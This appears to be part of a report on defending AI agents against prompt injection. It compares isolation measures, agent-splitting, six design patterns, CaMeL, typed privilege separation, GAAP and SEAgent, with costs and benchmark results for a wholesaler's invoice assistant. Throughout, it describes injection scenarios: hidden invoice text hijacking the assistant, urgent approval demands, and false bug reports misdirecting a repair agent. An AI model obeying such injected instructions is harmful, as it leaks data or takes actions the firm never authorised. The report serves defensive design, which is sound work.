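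*Shadow AI* is the use of AI tools without a company's approval. Mandiant found that some business units had "carte blanche" to deploy AI tools without IT review, and that security teams often had little power to stop them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) notes that some employees break the rules deliberately and others by accident. IBM's 2025 research suggested that shadow AI could add an average of $670,000 to the cost of a breach, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

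None of these findings measures how much shadow AI results from strict controls. Mandiant's business units seem to have faced too few controls rather than too many. IBM's figure may partly reflect generally weak security at companies with a lot of shadow AI. Still, people plausibly work around a tool that can't do their job, and a workaround can undo the protection the design provides. If the sales manager exports the customer database and uploads it to a public chatbot, the account boundary no longer protects that copy.

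The wholesaler should therefore record the questions its assistant can't answer and give staff a quick way to request access. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends controls that reflect how people work. It also suggests software that monitors the use of outside AI services, though it considers education the most effective safeguard.

### Narrow roles and fresh virtual machines

The easiest alternative to a separate account is a narrow role in an existing one. It takes a few hours to write and, if every policy is correct, keeps the agent away from the same data as a separate account would. But, as described earlier, a single mistaken policy within one account can be enough to expose payroll.

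Another option is a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a separate computer, that runs for one session only. For the invoice assistant it would work like this:

1. The finance system starts a clean virtual machine for one invoice.
2. The machine loads the assistant's software and receives temporary credentials.
3. The assistant drafts the payment and saves it outside the machine.
4. The finance system destroys the machine, including any files or programs left on it.

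This separates each session from the next. If hidden text in one invoice makes the assistant alter its own software, a clean copy handles the next invoice. Sessions running at the same time can't read each other's files either, unless the software that separates the machines has a flaw.

A fresh machine doesn't reduce what the role can access, however. If the role can read all 5,000 invoices, a hijacked assistant can read them all in its first session. Instructions stored in long-term memory will also remain after the machine is deleted. The computing cost is small for short tasks: at an assumed $0.10 an hour and three minutes an invoice, 5,000 sessions would cost $25 a year, plus the time each machine takes to start. Fresh machines are a good addition for an agent that runs code or serves many users, but they can't replace limits on data access.

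### Splitting work among agents

NCC Group's two-model design, in which the model that reads untrusted text can't act on it, also works with larger groups of agents. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes how the software company uses this approach in a product that approves or refuses employees' requests for access to systems. One group of agents reads the employees' messages, and another can approve requests but never sees the original wording. If someone writes "this is critical, please approve immediately", the first group should report that the request is urgent and leave out the instruction to approve it.

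The protection depends on what passes between the agents. ConductorOne says the first agent usually chooses from a fixed list of values, which leaves an attacker no room for instructions. Sometimes it instead writes a summary, which ConductorOne describes as cleaned. A hijacked agent could still put instructions in the summary, and the company publishes no measurements of how often that would work.

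Jing and colleagues find that damage is much harder to undo once an attack has spread through agents' messages and shared memory than it is with a single agent. Ten agents that exchange free text and share one memory may be less safe than one agent with a narrow role. Splitting work among agents also means more model calls and more software to maintain. It works best when each agent has its own role. A company can put the agents that read outsiders' text in a different account from the agents that take actions.

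### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) try to make this kind of separation more exact. They start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can reliably guarantee this, so their patterns limit what an agent can do.

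1. **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings.
2. **Plan then execute.** The model chooses all its tool calls before reading any untrusted data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, hidden text in the calendar can change the body of the email but can't add another action.
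3. **Map-reduce.** A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. Software or another model then combines the answers. A malicious file can get itself wrongly marked as an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are read.
4. **Dual LLM.** This adds a safeguard to the two-model design. The answer from the model that reads untrusted text goes into a named container, such as VAR. The model with tools can tell ordinary software to send an email to the address in VAR, but it never sees the address itself.
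5. **Code then execute.** The model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted text arrives. The program can call tools and use other models to process text.
6. **Context minimisation.** The software deletes text that the model no longer needs. If a customer asks for a car quote and adds instructions to offer a large discount, the model turns the request into a database search. The software then removes the customer's message before the model writes the quote.

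The first five patterns mainly address untrusted data that the agent fetches, and the sixth mainly addresses the user's own message. None of them ensures that the data is true, and neither does the fixed format for draft payments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also say that every agent should, as far as possible, have ordinary protections such as a sandbox for its actions.

Map-reduce suits the invoice assistant. One model reads one invoice and returns a few checked fields, which is nearly the same as the fixed format recommended earlier. A general office assistant is harder to fit into any of these patterns because its users expect it to change its plan when it finds something new.

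### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler asks an assistant to summarise this month's packaging invoices and email the summary to Maria in accounts.

1. A model that sees only the clerk's request writes a program to find the invoices, summarise them and email Maria.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
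3. When the program needs to summarise an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data and applies the labels to anything the program derives from it. This technique is called *information flow control*.
5. Before a tool call sends data anywhere, the interpreter checks the labels against rules set in advance. One rule might allow invoice data to go only to the firm's own staff.

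A malicious invoice can spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient. The drawback is that the program can't change after the assistant has read the invoices. If an invoice refers to a credit note that the program wasn't written to fetch, the summary will leave out that note.

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The tests ran CaMeL with GPT-5 because it did much worse with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also cites a finding by AgentDyn's developers that CaMeL completed 0% of tasks on their benchmark, where tasks often require unexpected steps. CaMeL is therefore better suited to predictable work than to general assistance.

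### Type-directed privilege separation

In the dual LLM pattern, the model with tools never sees the untrusted text, so it can't base a decision on what the text says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets some information through. The model that reads the text may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list. It can return several of these at once, but the software limits the length of any list so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

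The hardest test case was an agent that fixes bugs. Anyone can file a bug report on a public software project, so a report may contain a prompt injection.

1. A model without access to the real code reads the report and examines a copy of the project.
2. It returns the type of bug from a fixed list, together with numbers that identify the suspicious files and lines.
3. A planning agent that hasn't read the report uses these values to write three possible plans.
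4. Another model, which has read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
5. The agent that makes the repair receives the chosen plan and the values from step 2, and works on a clean copy of the code.

The protection reduced the share of cases in which an injection made the agent create an unwanted file from 98.9% to zero, but it also reduced the share of bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45.0%. According to Jacob and colleagues, fewer bugs were fixed because the repairing agent no longer saw the explanations in ordinary language.

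The method did not make agents less useful on two simpler tasks. A shopping agent reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, then took the median of each score across reviews. A scheduling agent reduced emails to a list of possible meeting times. Both agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so their completion rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The guarantee is also limited, despite the 0% attack rate. The shopping agent still read the rest of the product page, so the design protected it from dishonest reviewers but not from a dishonest seller who put instructions in the description. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still supply misleading values. For example, a false bug report could send the repairing agent to the wrong file.

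### Newer designs from 2026

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, which controls where an agent can send private data while letting the agent revise its plan as it works. The user's private details are in a database outside the model, and the agent refers to them by name, such as "passport number". Each tool has a description of who receives the data sent to it. Before the agent sends a private detail, GAAP checks whether the user has already allowed the recipient to have it. If not, GAAP asks the user and saves the answer. It also logs what each outside service has received, because a later reply from that service may contain the same data.

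A test of GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol used seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. All seven attacks worked on some tasks against an unprotected agent, and five worked against an agent with a second model checking its tool calls. None worked against GAAP. When there was no attack, GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent.

GAAP raised the total cost of the 157 tasks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn from about $28 to $81, and the average time per task from 28 seconds to 188. If processing one of the wholesaler's invoices cost the same as one of these tasks, GAAP would add about $1,670 a year for 5,000 invoices. In a separate test, it also asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, which brings back the risk that the user will approve by reflex.

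GAAP guarantees only that private data goes to approved recipients. It doesn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting a file or paying the wrong amount.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which also covers actions. An administrator labels every agent, tool and document collection, then writes rules about which paths information may take between them. A rule could block the payment tool whenever the agent's work depends on a document from outside the firm. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on two benchmarks and that the protected agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. They assume that the tools are trustworthy, and the administrator has to write correct labels and rules.

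| Design and test | Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed values, online shopping | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Typed values, scheduling | GPT-4o | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Typed values, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| GAAP, its own 20 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | All seven attacks worked on some tasks → 0% | Two fewer tasks |
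| GAAP, AgentDyn | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | About 10% lower |

Each team designed the attacks or chose the benchmarks for its own system, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. The zeros come from rules in ordinary software, so they are more reliable than a low attack rate achieved by training a model. But they hold only for the kinds of harm the rules cover, and only if the software has no flaws.

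### When a separate account is worth its cost

These designs and separate accounts protect against different failures. An account boundary can't stop a hijacked assistant from misusing access it already has, but a rule in GAAP or CaMeL about where invoice data may go can stop it from emailing invoices to a stranger. If an attacker uses a flaw in the interpreter to run code under the assistant's role, those rules no longer apply, but the payroll account still denies requests from that role.

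| Measure | What it separates | What it guarantees if it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account on AWS | The AI system from data in other accounts | No access unless both accounts allow it | Staff time |
| Narrow role in one account | The agent from data that no policy opens to it | No access beyond what the policies allow | A few hours, and greater exposure to a single mistake |
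| Fresh virtual machine | One session from the next | No leftover files or programs | Start-up time and a little computing |
| Split agents | Agents that read from agents that act | The reading agent can't use dangerous tools itself | More model calls and software |
| Restricted data flow | Untrusted text from actions, or private data from unapproved recipients | The text can't cause what the rules forbid | Unfinished tasks, slower work and higher model bills |

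The wholesaler can estimate whether the account pays for itself. In the earlier example, with independent mistakes, separate accounts reduced the expected number of records within reach from 25,040 to 7,004. The account costs about $4,154 a year if the firm spreads the set-up over three years. If each lost record costs $10 and a hijacker takes everything within reach, the account is worth its cost when the chance of a hijack in a year exceeds:

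$4,154 ÷ (18,036 × $10) = 2.3%

If the second mistake occurs in half the cases where the first does, the threshold rises to 4.1%. If one team or template always makes both mistakes, the separate account doesn't reduce the expected loss.

The wholesaler should therefore pay for a separate account if outsiders can put text in front of the agent, the firm holds valuable data that the agent never needs, and different people can write each account's policies. The case is stronger if the agent can run code, because that code can use every permission in the agent's role. A separate account is also useful for an agent that could run up a large bill, even if it handles no sensitive data. A very small firm, such as the agency with the $15 bill, could leave out the private connections and pay only for the hours of work.

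A narrow role is enough when the account contains little that the agent doesn't already need, or when leaks would cost the firm less than a few thousand dollars a year. It is also enough for a model that has no tools and only extracts a few checked fields from one document. The firm should reconsider when someone gives the agent a new tool, connects it to another data source or moves sensitive records into its account.
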